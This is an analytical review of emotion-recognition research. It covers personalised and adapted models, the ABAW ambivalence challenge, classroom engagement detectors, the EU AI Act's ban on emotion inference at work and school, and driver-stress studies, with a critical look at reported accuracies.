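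Training a model on a person's own data does help. *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* (2023) found that models trained and tested on the same person did significantly better than models trained on the group, although accuracy stayed relatively low. Larradet's review includes two small field studies that report scores for both kinds of model. The table compares them with a wristband experiment, *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Collected with a Wrist Device* (Mattern, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), in which participants sat still and wrote about sad, exciting, frightening and relaxing memories.

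| Task | People | Duration | Accuracy with the person's own data in training | Accuracy with only other people's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in a call centre | 9 | 7 days | 78% | 73% |
| Eight moods at work | 4 | 5 days | 70% | 62% |
| Four remembered emotions | 45 | One session | Up to 75% | 32% |

The gains in the two field studies are 5 and 8 points, from 13 people in total. The 43-point gain in the wristband experiment probably has little to do with a baseline. Each participant wrote about each emotion once, and the researchers cut the recording from each writing task into several pieces, so near-duplicates were in both the training and the test data, as in some of the speech studies. When Mattern and colleagues kept only one piece from each task, accuracy was 36%, compared with 25% for guessing.

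The field studies may have a milder version of this problem. Larradet and colleagues list their method as leave-one-out, which for a personal model presumably means holding back one report at a time. Other reports from the same day, affected by the same weather, coffee and sleep, could then stay in the training data. Heinisch and colleagues describe an early experiment in which one person's signals varied from day to day even when the emotion was the same. With a correction for this, the system recognised eight emotions with 81% accuracy over 20 days, but only for that person, who called up the emotions on purpose.

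A fair test of personal models would train each one on a person's first weeks of data and score it on later weeks, using naturally occurring emotions. The longest field study of emotion in Larradet's review, with six people over four weeks, used personal models that combined heart activity with phone data such as calls and location. The models recognised valence with an average accuracy of 68%, but the review lists the test method as leave-one-out, so the figure doesn't show how well a model works from one week to the next. A 16-day study of 11 people tested only general models, whose F1 scores ranged from 31% to 47%.

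## Methods for carrying a system into a new setting

Developers can adapt a trained system to a new setting by learning what is normal for an individual wearer, changing the system's thresholds, or adjusting it to unlabelled recordings from that setting. They can also start from a network trained on more varied data, or add words and voice to the images. The right choice depends on whether the base rates, the recordings or the link between recordings and labels have changed.

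Researchers have tried most of these remedies on the same natural dataset, BAH, which ABAW uses for its challenge on ambivalence and hesitancy. It contains 1,427 short webcam videos in which 300 people in Canada answer set questions about their habits. A system has to detect when someone is torn between wanting and not wanting to do something. The face alone reveals little of this conflict. In *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*, González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) report that always answering "no" gives a macro F1 of 0.446 on single frames, while the face networks they trained scored about 0.5.

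### Recalibrating for a new base rate

Recalibration addresses base-rate shift. It leaves the network unchanged and alters only how its scores become answers. If the mix of recordings within each label is the same in both settings, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected probability of a label ∝ original probability × (new base rate / old base rate)

The corrected values are then rescaled to add up to 1. For example, a system trained on BU-4DFE, where one video in six shows fear, might give an Aff-Wild2 frame a 60% probability of showing fear. Only 1.3% of Aff-Wild2's labelled frames show fear, so the corrected probability is 9%.

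Instead of using the formula, competition teams usually search for the adjustments that score best. *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* reports how much each adjustment added to one lightweight network's score in the combined challenge. For expressions, the team added a constant to the log-probability of each category, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability by a factor. For action units, it chose a separate threshold for each movement. The other steps were averaging the output over neighbouring frames and replacing it with the network's original AffectNet prediction where that prediction was very confident.

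| Step added | Valence-arousal (CCC) | Expressions (macro F1) | Action units (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output layers only | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Averaging valence and arousal over time | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Averaging expressions over time | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| A constant for each expression | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Confident AffectNet answers | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| A threshold for each action unit | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

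Recalibration in the strict sense added 0.05 for expressions and 0.02 for action units. The team chose the constants and thresholds on the same validation videos that produced these scores, so part of the gain may not carry over to new videos. The constants may also differ from the true base rates, because macro F1 gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

The correction depends on knowing the new base rate, which normally requires some labelled recordings from the new setting. Base rates can also differ between samples from the same setting. In BAH, 49% of the training videos contain ambivalence or hesitancy, compared with 61% of the test videos, although the questions and the recording procedure were the same. Recalibration also can't improve how a system ranks cases. For AU6 on the UNBC recordings, where the ranking had got worse, the best threshold would have recovered little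 of the lost performance.

### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining on many kinds of faces or voices mainly addresses covariate shift, because fewer recordings will be unlike the network's training data. Netease, for example, pretrained a masked autoencoder on a large face collection, and some speech networks learn by predicting masked stretches of sound.

Nearly all the top teams in ABAW's tenth edition started from such networks, but most published results don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of other design choices. The 2024 combined challenge allows a rough comparison. Netease scored 1.53 on the private test, and HSEmotion came second with 1.25, down from 1.49 on validation. HSEmotion used light networks trained on AffectNet and much the same adjustments as in the table. The 2026 paper concludes that calibration improves results more than a heavier network would, but its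 experiment can't show this because it compares only two light networks.

A bigger network doesn't help much if it learns from the same faces. In *Multimodal Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Personalized Digital Health Interventions*, González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of one network design, with 18 to 152 layers, to recognise expressions in over half a million internet faces, and then trained them on the BAH dataset. With neighbouring frames as context, the smallest and largest versions both scored 0.508 on the test videos.

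Newer speech networks may help more than older sound features, which gave a macro F1 of 0.47 on BAH's test frames. HSEmotion's 2026 system, which used the speech network HuBERT, reached 0.53 with sound alone on the validation frames. Faces-only scores were 0.52 in both cases, which suggests the two sets of frames are about equally hard.

Broad pretraining doesn't teach a network a particular dataset's labels. CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of captioned web images, can classify a face by comparing it with short descriptions. Sharafi, Zeeshan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos*, tested it on BioVid, laboratory recordings of people exposed to painful heat. Without further training, its accuracy was 50% and its macro F1 was 0.333, the same scores a system would get by always giving one answer in a balanced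 two-way task. After training on other participants' labelled faces, its macro F1 was 0.666.

### Adapting to recordings without labels

Unlabelled recordings from the new setting are easy to collect, and they show how its faces and voices differ from the training data. Some methods adjust the network until its internal features have similar statistics in both settings. Others run the system on the new recordings and train it on its most confident answers, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. Both approaches assume that the labels mean the same thing in the new setting, so they suit covariate shift.

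In their 2026 experiments, González-González and colleagues treated each test participant as a new setting. The table gives the average macro F1 for single frames, using faces only.

| Version | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.489 |
| Matching feature statistics | 0.493 |
| Matching statistics and pseudo-labels, by participant | 0.542 |
| Adapting without access to the original training data (best method) | 0.517 |
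| Training on the participant's own labels | 0.586 |

The best adaptation method that used no labels closed about half of the gap between no adaptation and training on the person's own labels. But even training on the person's own labels gave a low score, so most of the difficulty has other causes. Before adaptation, the standard deviation of scores across participants was 0.10, about twice the average gain from adaptation.

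#### Adaptation during use

Test-time adaptation goes further and changes the system while it is running, with no way to check whether the change helped. *TempT* (2023) reports that TENT, a common method, consistently lowered scores on Aff-Wild2, probably because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and the network adapts to a handful of similar pictures. TempT instead adjusts the network so that its output changes less abruptly from frame to frame. This raised the average F1, and on one video the score rose from 0.39 to 0.47. Averaging the output over time, as HSEmotion did, also reduces abrupt changes, without altering the network.

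Pseudo-labels cause further problems in video. *Test-Time Adaptation with Online Personalized Energy-Based Cache for Fine-Grained Video Expression Recognition* (2026) notes that when methods store past frames as examples, the video may contain no example of some expressions, similar frames can fill the memory, and one wrong pseudo-label can lead to more. Similarly, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-to-Discriminative Test-Time Adaptation via Manifold-Aware Diffusion and Bayesian Distillation*, write that adapting systems that infer sentiment from several signals often produces "confident but wrong" predictions.

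One approach is to predict whether adaptation will help before trying it. In *Topology-Guided Test-Time Adaptation via Persistent Homology*, Mutlu, Honarmand and colleagues (2026) examine the network's internal responses to ten frames at a time. They treat the responses as points, link similar ones, and measure which clusters and loops persist as they relax the standard for similarity. They summarize these measurements in 30 numbers, which a small classifier uses to predict whether to adapt the network. The idea is that adaptation is safe only when the pattern is stable.

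On 558 Aff-Wild2 videos, this selective version of TempT improved average F1 by 2.5% over adapting every time, and the researchers observed no video on which it did harm. The check took less than 1% of TempT's running time. However, training the classifier requires labels, because it learns from cases in which the effect of adaptation is known. It is unclear how well it would predict that effect on recordings very unlike its training data.

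### Adapting to one person

A calm face can look stern on one person and cheerful on another. Earlier adaptation methods needed examples of every expression from the new person, but a developer can usually obtain only a short clip of the person's calm face. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case.

The researchers first train an ordinary expression classifier on labelled videos of many people. They then train a small "translator" on pairs of people. It changes the averages and spreads of the classifier's internal features for one person's face to match the other person's. A penalty discourages any change in the classifier's answer, so the translator learns to change the identity while keeping the expression. For a new user, the researchers adjust only the translator, using a few neutral frames.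 The original videos don't have to be moved, which helps with privacy.

The cache method in the 2026 paper by Sharafi and colleagues needs no training during use. Before deployment, the researchers store a small set of typical examples from each person in the training data. When a new person appears, the system finds the three people whose overall feature statistics are closest to the new person's and keeps their examples as a fixed reference. It then adds a frame from the new person's video only if the frame's predicted label matches the majority of the last three frames, the system is fairly confident, and the fixed reference gives the same label. To classify a frame, the system adds the most similar stored examples to the frame's features and subtracts stored examples of uncertain cases.

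Each method was tested on ten people per dataset. StressID, like BioVid, is a laboratory dataset, and it contains recordings of people doing stressful tasks. The table gives F1 before and after adaptation.

| Dataset | Feature translation | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| BioVid (laboratory, pain) | 0.65 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.79 |
| StressID (laboratory, stress) | 0.45 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.68 |
| BAH (home webcams, ambivalence) | 0.15 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
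| Aff-Wild2 (YouTube, expressions) | 0.21 → 0.54 | – |

The cache method gained 0.12 and 0.23 in the laboratory but only 0.01 on home webcams. In a laboratory, the camera, light and task stay the same, so the main thing that changes is the person, which is what the method corrects for. On BAH, its accuracy rose from 60% to 69% but macro F1 barely changed, so much of the improvement probably came from giving the more common answer more often. The adapted macro F1 is below the 0.446 for always answering "no" on BAH's full test set, although the ten people here may have a different base rate.

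The large gains from feature translation on natural data need more caution. In a two-way task, always giving the more common answer yields a macro F1 of at least 0.33, so a starting score of 0.15 on BAH means either that the system was nearly always wrong or that the researchers scored only the ambivalent class. Training on the person's own labels gave 0.95 on BAH in this paper but 0.59 in the 2026 comparison from the same laboratory, so the two tests must have differed in some important way. In this paper's test, near-identical neighbouring frames may have ended up in both the training and the test data.

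Some of the published scores also have a pattern that separate measurements would not produce. On Aff-Wild2, feature translation beats the unadapted system by exactly 33.96 points for each of the ten people, and every other pair of methods also differs by a constant amount. On StressID, the ten people's scores stay in the same ratio to one another under every method. The individual scores on these two datasets therefore can't be independent results, and another team needs to confirm the averages. The BioVid scores for feature translation vary as expected, and three repeated runs gave almost the same average. In the cache paper, however, the stored reference raises the BioVid score by exactly 0.7 points for eight of the ten people.

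On BioVid, feature translation scored only 0.58 for one older participant, whose age group tends to show weaker and more varied reactions to pain. Pairing this person during training with younger people who had matching expressions raised the score by about 7%. The cache method is limited because it needs the new person's recordings in advance to choose the reference. Building the reference from one video at a time reduced accuracy only slightly (81.0% against 80.8%) but took about four times as long.

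### Words, voice and scene in the ambivalence and hesitancy challenge

Recalibration and adaptation use the signal a system already has. Adding another signal can help with concept shift, for example by distinguishing a smile at a joke from a smile at a reprimand. ABAW's ambivalence and hesitancy challenge shows how much words can add.

The participants recorded themselves on their own devices while an on-screen avatar guided them through seven questions in random order. One question was about something they enjoyed but wished they would stop doing, and another was about something they had been putting off. The researchers did not tell them what reaction each question was meant to provoke. The answers lasted 27 seconds on average, and episodes of ambivalence or hesitancy lasted about four seconds.

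Three trained annotators labelled the videos, one annotator per video, looking for conflicts between words, voice, face and posture. In a check on about ten videos, the annotators' agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.65 on whether a video contained ambivalence or hesitancy and 0.41 on which frames did. Participants could also rate their own emotional response, but the researchers did not use those ratings as labels.

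The 11th ABAW competition required one yes-or-no answer per video. In *Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition*, Ryumina, Markitantov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each signal. The words came from transcripts, and the scene model processed 16 whole frames from each video to capture posture and background. The table gives macro F1.

| Input | Validation | Public test | Private test |
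|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.742 |
| Voice | 0.702 | 0.693 | – |
| Face | 0.641 | 0.613 | – |
| Scene | 0.611 | 0.612 | – |
| All four | 0.761 | 0.741 | 0.782 |

Because words were the strongest signal, the combined model starts from the features of the transcript and lets each other signal correct them:

combined features = words + (voice gate × voice correction) + (face gate × face correction) + (scene gate × scene correction)

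Each gate is a value between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from both the words and the other signal. If the voice adds nothing to a particular answer, its gate can stay near zero, so that the model relies almost entirely on the words.

In *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition via Cross-Attention and Gated Fusion* (2026), the combined model reached 78.2% on the private test, 4 points more than a model using words alone. That test had 152 videos from 30 people, so the gain amounts to about six videos. The gain also appeared on the other two sets, at 2.0 and 3.6 points, which makes it more credible.

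The 10th edition's winner scored 0.727 with about twenty models on that edition's private test of 525 videos. The 11th edition reused those videos as its public test, on which the single RAS model scored 0.741. The improvement on the same videos is therefore about 1.5 points rather than 5.5, and by then every team could see the labels.

Other teams' results also suggest that most of the accuracy comes from the words. In *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge*, a simple classifier that received only the transcript scored 0.734 on the 525 videos. The team's combination of face, voice and words scored 0.731, even though the team had tuned it on those same videos. The tenth edition's runner-up tried to detect conflict between signals directly by calculating the differences between the features of each pair. It scored 0.715, compared with 0.714 for the third-placed team, so looking for conflict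 gave no clear advantage.

*CF-Net* (2026) reports that that third-placed team had scored 0.830 on the validation set, which illustrates how easily a system can overfit 124 videos. CF-Net personalises features for each speaker without labels and keeps its pretrained networks fixed. Its score rose slightly, from 0.716 on validation to 0.736 on the 11th edition's private test.

Words may help mainly because a transcript usually reveals which question the person is answering, and two of the seven questions were written to bring out ambivalence and hesitancy. A classifier could gain by recognising the question rather than the hesitancy, much as the EEG systems recognised the film clip. Testing on new people does not rule this out, because all participants answered from the same seven questions. Ruling it out would require testing on answers to a question that was not used in training.

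### General multimodal language models

A multimodal language model accepts pictures or video along with text, so developers can describe the task in words instead of training the model on labelled examples. In principle, this avoids fitting the model to one dataset's faces. In 2026, González-González and colleagues tested two such models, Video-LLaVA and AffectGPT, on BAH's 525 test videos. Video-LLaVA is a general model with seven billion parameters, and AffectGPT is specialised in emotion. They scored both models by macro F1 for whole videos.

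| Instruction | Video-LLaVA | AffectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| "Ambivalent" or "non-ambivalent", no explanation | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| With a general definition of ambivalence | 0.333 | 0.377 |
| With that definition and the transcript | 0.634 | 0.644 |
| With the transcript and a definition based on wanting and not wanting change | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| With the general definition and the transcript, after training on BAH | 0.714 | 0.723 |

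With the plain instruction, Video-LLaVA answered "non-ambivalent" for every video. Adding the transcript roughly doubled both models' scores, so they were relying mainly on the words. Changing one reasonable definition for another then lowered Video-LLaVA's score by 24 points. A developer who has no labelled videos from the new setting can't tell in advance which wording will work.

Neither model came close to the 0.734 of HSEmotion's transcript classifier without training on the task, but both nearly matched it after training. In the tenth edition, Kollias and colleagues list an entry built on a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, in fourth place with 0.675. These models have worked better as part of a trained system, as in the RAS entry that won the valence and arousal challenge.

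Video-LLaVA dates from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to the best current models, which are much stronger. The 2025 models tested on photographs without task training, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on some natural datasets but not on others. A stronger model may need less help with the wording of an instruction or with faint expressions, but the instruction will still need to state which labelling rules a dataset follows.

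### When the missing information is outside the recording

Suppose an office system receives only pictures of smiling employees. In the earlier made-up example, people smile equally often after a joke and after a reprimand, but 90% of smiles after a joke mean amusement, compared with 10% after a reprimand. If the pictures are identical and half come from each situation, a system is right 50% of the time whether it always answers "amused" or always answers "not amused". If it also received the situation for each picture, it could be right 90% of the time.

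No method that uses only the pictures can recover those 40 points. A larger network receives the same picture in both cases, so it gives the same answer. Unlabelled adaptation corrects for differences between the pictures from the two settings, but people smile equally often in both, so there is no difference to correct. Recalibrating for the lower base rate of amusement does better, but it lowers the estimate for smiles after a reprimand only to 46%, when the true figure is 10%.

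Training on labelled examples of reprimands would correct the system's answers for reprimands, but only if the system could tell when one was happening. A microphone could pick up the manager's words, but if the reprimand came by email an hour earlier, neither the camera nor the microphone would have recorded it.

Personalisation is also limited, because a short neutral clip shows what someone's resting face looks like but not how that person smiles when embarrassed. BAH's annotators dealt with ambiguous videos partly by watching the same person's other answers, which a system that receives one video at a time can't do. Even the annotators could not detect a doubt that a participant kept entirely to herself. A system could learn of it only by asking her, and only if she was willing to answer.

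## Recognising students' emotions in learning

A pupil who can't solve a physics puzzle is probably confused or frustrated, and one who finds it too easy may be bored. Neither is likely to be afraid or disgusted. *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms* (Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which basic emotions other than happiness were infrequent during 30 to 90 minutes of learning with a computer. Happiness, engagement, boredom, confusion, frustration, curiosity and anxiety were much more common.

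Students' emotions matter to teachers because they correlate with short-term and long-term outcomes, including college attendance, as *Studying Affect Dynamics and Chronometry Using Sensor-Free Detectors* notes. But the usual lists of expression categories contain neither boredom nor confusion, so a system trained on them can only label a bored face neutral, sad or "other".

Adding the missing labels solves only part of the problem, because pupils' faces move so little. Bosch and colleagues compared pupils' facial and head movements in each state with those in all other states, and expressed the differences in standard deviations. Among the ten measurements their software selected most often for each state, the largest difference was 0.16 for engagement and about 0.4 for boredom, confusion and frustration. For boredom and confusion, the largest difference was in side-to-side head turning,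 not in the face. The differences for delight were larger, from 0.9 to 2.1.

### Webcams in a school computer room

Bosch and colleagues recorded 137 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, at a public school in the south-eastern United States. They played a physics game in groups of about 20, with a $30 webcam on each monitor, and could talk, fidget and look at each other's screens. Trained observers in the room watched one pupil at a time for up to 20 seconds and labelled the pupil's state based on face, speech, posture, gestures and progress in the game. The labels therefore drew on information that the webcam did not record.

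For each observation, the researchers used FACET to measure action units and head position in the preceding 3 to 12 seconds of video. They added a measure of body movement, trained a separate detector for each state, and tested the detectors on pupils who were not in the training data. The last column of the table can be calculated from the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate.

| State | Base rate | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
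|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 74.7% | 0.68 | 66% | 39% | 83% |
| Frustration | 14.3% | 0.63 | 59% | 37% | 21% |
| Boredom | 4.1% | 0.61 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Delight | 2.9% | 0.87 | 69% | 17% | 11% |
| Confusion | 2.7% | 0.65 | 42% | 25% | 4% |

All five detectors performed better than chance, but only about one in 16 boredom detections was correct. Even the 83% precision for engagement is a small improvement on the 75% that labelling every pupil as engaged would have given.

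The scores also leave out the 34% of cases in which FACET could not track the face for even one second, because of poor light, turned heads, hands in front of faces or fast movement. These cases probably included many of the most restless pupils. To cover the missing cases, the researchers built further detectors from the game's log files, which record actions such as attempts at a level. The log detectors had a mean AUC of 0.57, against 0.67 for the face detectors. A combination of the two reached 0.64 and worked in 98% of cases.

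Detecting students' emotions was also difficult in the laboratory. In an earlier laboratory study of people learning to program, two of the same researchers detected confusion and frustration 22% and 23% better than chance, but boredom only 4% better. In another laboratory, a different team detected engagement with an AUC of 0.73, not far above the 0.68 in the school. The software, labels and students differed, so the gap of 0.05 only roughly indicates how much detection worsens in a classroom.

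#### Other days, other classes, other schools

The detectors worked almost as well on a different day. Their average AUC was 0.640 when the researchers trained and tested them on recordings from the same day, and 0.627 when they trained them on one day and tested them on the other. Testing on different class periods, and so at different times of day, lowered the average by about 2%. All these tests used pupils who were not in the detector's training data.

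However, the two days had the same kind of session, school, game, cameras and observers. Bosch and colleagues expected the task to be harder across several schools. They describe an experiment by Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014) with log-based detectors for urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on all three groups had an average AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for those trained on one group and tested on another, which is almost no better than guessing.

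Bosch and colleagues also tested how well their detectors transferred between boys and girls, and between pupils they perceived as white and all others. They found little loss, and some scores rose. Detectors of confusion trained on white pupils had an AUC of 0.67 when tested on white pupils and 0.77 when tested on the others. The researchers attribute such rises to different base rates. Chance is another likely reason, because the whole study had only about 35 usable observations of confusion.

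### Learning software without a camera

Log files are easier to collect than video, so they allow far larger studies. Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello (2019), in *Time to Scale*, used 133,966 reports of 18 emotional states from 69,174 students using an American online mathematics platform over a school year. Their models used only general actions, such as watching a video or taking a quiz, so face tracking and lighting could not cause errors. Models trained on algebra students also carried over to 28,458 geometry students.

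The models were weak, though. The average rank correlation between predicted and labelled states was 0.25, ranging from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. Predictions this weak may reveal a pattern across thousands of students, but they are of very little use for judging one student's state at a given moment.

Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) used data from the same 69,174 students in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*. They grouped students by demographic features and by how they used the platform, and found that models trained on one group did similarly well on others. This result is more encouraging than that of Ocumpaugh and colleagues, perhaps because the study had many more students, all using the same platform, though weak models also have less accuracy to lose.

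### Engagement recognition in 2026

Recent work focuses on engagement, which researchers usually label in a few levels. In *PriorNet*, Vedernikov (2026) adapted a video network already trained on faces and tested it on four sets of webcam-style recordings. The table compares its scores with the best earlier result Vedernikov lists for each set. Weighted F1 is the average of each category's F1 score, weighted by how common the category is.

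| Dataset | People | Label | Earlier best | PriorNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngageNet | 127 adults aged 18 to 37 | Four levels, from three experts | 71.2% accuracy | 73.6% accuracy |
| DAiSEE | 112 | Four levels | 67.5% accuracy | 69.1% accuracy |
| PAFE | 15, watching online lectures | Their own answers: focused or not | 0.74 weighted F1 | 0.78 weighted F1 |
| DREAMS | 32, watching varied material | Their own rating every 40 seconds | 0.43 weighted F1 | 0.52 weighted F1 |

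The EngageNet figure comes from the public validation set, which has 1,071 clips of only 11 people. PriorNet's lead of 2.3 points amounts to about 25 clips, and a different 11 people could easily change the order of the systems. Self-reported labels may partly explain the low score on DREAMS, because a person's face may not show the state they report. They are not the whole explanation, since PAFE also uses self-reports and its score is much higher. PAFE's task is easier, and DREAMS has only 781 usable segments.

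PriorNet's largest single gain in accuracy came from how it handled frames in which the software found no face. Most systems drop these frames. Vedernikov replaced them with blank images so that the network could detect when a face was missing, and this alone raised accuracy on EngageNet from 68.9% to 71.2%. People who turn away from the screen are often less engaged. However, a dark room can also hide a face, so a system that learns to link missing faces with low engagement could rate students as less engaged because of poor lighting.

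#### Cameras on the classroom wall

Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, used one camera on the wall to film 6 to 11 students in university engineering classes. Their system cuts each student's video into three-second pieces and labels each piece with one of 13 actions, such as writing, listening or playing with a phone. A language model then classifies the student as "engaged" or "disengaged" based on the sequence of actions over two minutes and what most of the other students were doing.

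The researchers trained the action recogniser on clips of seven people performing the 13 actions in a controlled setting. It labelled 97.9% of similar test clips correctly, but only 67.0% of the video frames from real lectures. Accuracy fell partly because the task was harder, since real actions run into one another and students block the camera's view of their neighbours. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025, did slightly better on the lecture frames, at 69.8%.

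Experts in psychology and education labelled 455 two-minute clips from three lectures, 400 of them as engaged. The full system had a weighted F1 of 0.88 and an accuracy of 88%, but labelling every clip as engaged would have been just as accurate. For the disengaged clips, F1 was 0.52. The system found about half of them, and about half of the clips it labelled as disengaged were actually engaged.

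Abdelkawy and colleagues then tried the system on a lecture from another course, with eight new students, and F1 for disengaged clips rose to 0.73. This was mainly because students were disengaged in 35% of the new clips, compared with 12% in the first course. If the share had been 12% again, with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the second course, F1 would have been about 0.60. The system did keep working with new students and a new teacher.

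### No agreed meaning of engagement

Abdelkawy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of engagement: what students do, how they feel about learning, and how much mental effort they put in. A student can take notes while thinking about something else. The datasets differ in which kind they label, how much time each label covers and who assigns the labels, so a prediction of "engaged" for the same faces can be correct on one dataset and wrong on another.

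The same movement also means different things in different tasks. A student who turns to a neighbour during a lecture has probably stopped paying attention, but during a group discussion the student is doing what the teacher asked. A student who stares at a laptop may be solving a problem or reading social media. This is another case of concept shift, and a system trained on people watching online lectures would probably misjudge pupils working with pen and paper.

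Giving the system more context is sensible, but so far it has helped only a little. When Abdelkawy and colleagues removed the information about the other students, F1 for disengaged clips fell only from 0.52 to 0.51. Even with actions labelled by hand, the language model reached only 0.68. Some students were drawing on their tablets, which the list of actions counted as writing, and others were daydreaming while sitting as if listening.

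Observers in the school study also recorded frustration more often in girls (17.5% of observations) than in boys (7.4%). The girls may have been more frustrated or shown it more openly, or the observers may have interpreted the same behaviour differently in girls and boys. A detector trained on these labels would reproduce the difference whatever its cause.

### From detecting an emotion to helping the student

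A correlation between students' emotions and their results does not show that software can improve the results by responding to the emotions. Bored students may do worse because the lessons don't suit them, and a friendly message would not change that. Bosch and colleagues left responding to students' emotions for later work. Hutt's, Vedernikov's and Abdelkawy's teams also measured how well their systems matched labels. These results don't show whether students learn more when a program acts on the output, and there is little evidence that they do.

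False alarms make it harder for emotion detectors to benefit pupils. If the school detector checked each of 20 pupils for boredom once a minute in a 55-minute lesson, it would raise about 26 correct alarms and 380 false ones at the rates in the table. Bosch and colleagues therefore recommend responses that do no harm when they are wrong. For example, a game might offer an easier level after a pupil struggles, without telling the pupil that they seem frustrated.

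The software may also respond too late. *From Reaction to Anticipation* points out that detectors identify a state only once students are already in it, and that the training labels often mark it some time after it began. The paper proposes predicting future states instead, which gives the software more time to act but requires it to infer a state that hasn't happened yet.

### The European Union's ban

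Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the unofficial *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban, in effect since February 2025, among nine prohibited practices. A school in the EU therefore may not use a webcam system that labels pupils as bored or frustrated in ordinary lessons, however accurate it is.

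Recital 44, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for the Act, raises doubts about the science behind emotion recognition. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does so differently at different times. It lists the main shortcomings of these systems as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also cites the risk of discrimination and the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can rarely refuse, so better accuracy would answer only some of its objections.

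The classroom results support the concern about reliability more clearly than the concern about generalisability. The school detectors lost little accuracy when tested on another day or with another class, but they were often wrong even without such a change.

The recitals also narrow the ban. They describe emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a detector that uses only quiz and video logs probably falls outside it. They do not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, and they give therapeutic use as an example of a permitted medical purpose.

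Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 without lifting the ban. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including new prohibitions on sexual deepfakes, but none affects emotion recognition at school or work. The Commission classes emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk, and the omnibus delays the start of the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

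## Recognising drivers' emotions on the road

BMW, Kia and Mercedes-Benz have taken first steps towards cars that respond to the driver's emotions, according to *The Empathetic Car* (Liu, Koch and colleagues, 2021). A car that detected stress could divert phone calls to voicemail or show only the most important navigation prompts. One that detected anger might change the music. Developers often include distraction among the states to detect. It isn't an emotion, but the same camera can pick up a driver looking at a phone.

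Evidence that anger causes crashes is mixed. *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk* describes an experiment in which people who easily get angry at the wheel were twice as likely to crash in a simulator as people who rarely do. It also describes two studies in which driving anger predicted near misses but not crashes. Crashes are rare, so a small study could easily miss a real effect. These studies also measured a person's general tendency to get angry, while a car would have to detect anger as it happens. Zhai and Öztürk (2025), in *The Path to Driving Aggression and Crash Risk*, measure that tendency separately from aggressive ways of expressing anger. The distinction matters because an angry driver who drives normally may not be dangerous.

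Drowsiness is a separate problem from emotion and is easier to detect. A tired driver's eyelids stay closed for longer, the head nods and the car drifts in its lane. These signs mean much the same thing in everyone, and many production cars already monitor the steering or the eyes and warn a driver who seems tired. Anger has no equivalent sign, so a system's ability to detect drowsiness is not evidence that it can detect anger. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, which would affect lorry drivers, does not cover fatigue.

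### Measuring stress on the roads around Boston

Healey and Picard (2005), in *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors*, had people drive a fixed route of more than 20 miles in a Volvo fitted with a computer. Each drive began and ended with 15 minutes of rest in a garage, with the driver's eyes closed. In between, the driver followed a busy main street with cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians, took a highway between two toll booths, and came back the same way. Sensors recorded the heart's electrical activity, breathing, muscle tension in the left shoulder, and skin conductance on the left hand and foot.

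Healey and Picard labelled rest as low stress, highway driving as medium and city driving as high. In questionnaires after the drives, the drivers on average ranked the three in the same order. The researchers then took 112 five-minute segments from 24 drives and calculated 22 measurements for each. They trained a simple classifier on 111 segments, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every segment. The classifier was 97.4% accurate, and its three errors were all confusions between highway and city driving.

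This is much easier than recognising what a driver feels. Someone resting with closed eyes isn't steering, braking or looking around, and city driving involves more of all three than a clear highway does. Body signals respond to such activity as well as to emotion, so a classifier could recognise the three situations even if the driver enjoyed city traffic. The researchers also expressed heart rate, breathing and muscle tension as differences from the first rest period, so the values in any segment from that period were almost bound to be close to zero.

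The classifier had also usually trained on other data from the driver it was tested on, and often on other parts of the same trip, because three drivers made 21 of the 27 recorded drives and each drive passed through every kind of segment twice.

Labels assigned by segment also miss stress that doesn't come from the road. One driver became unusually agitated during the final rest because they needed the toilet, but that period was still labelled "low stress". An earlier analysis, *SmartCar* (Healey and Picard, 2000), used drivers' questionnaires to group fifteen events along a route into four stress levels. These labels are closer to the drivers' own experience, but each one still covers a whole event.

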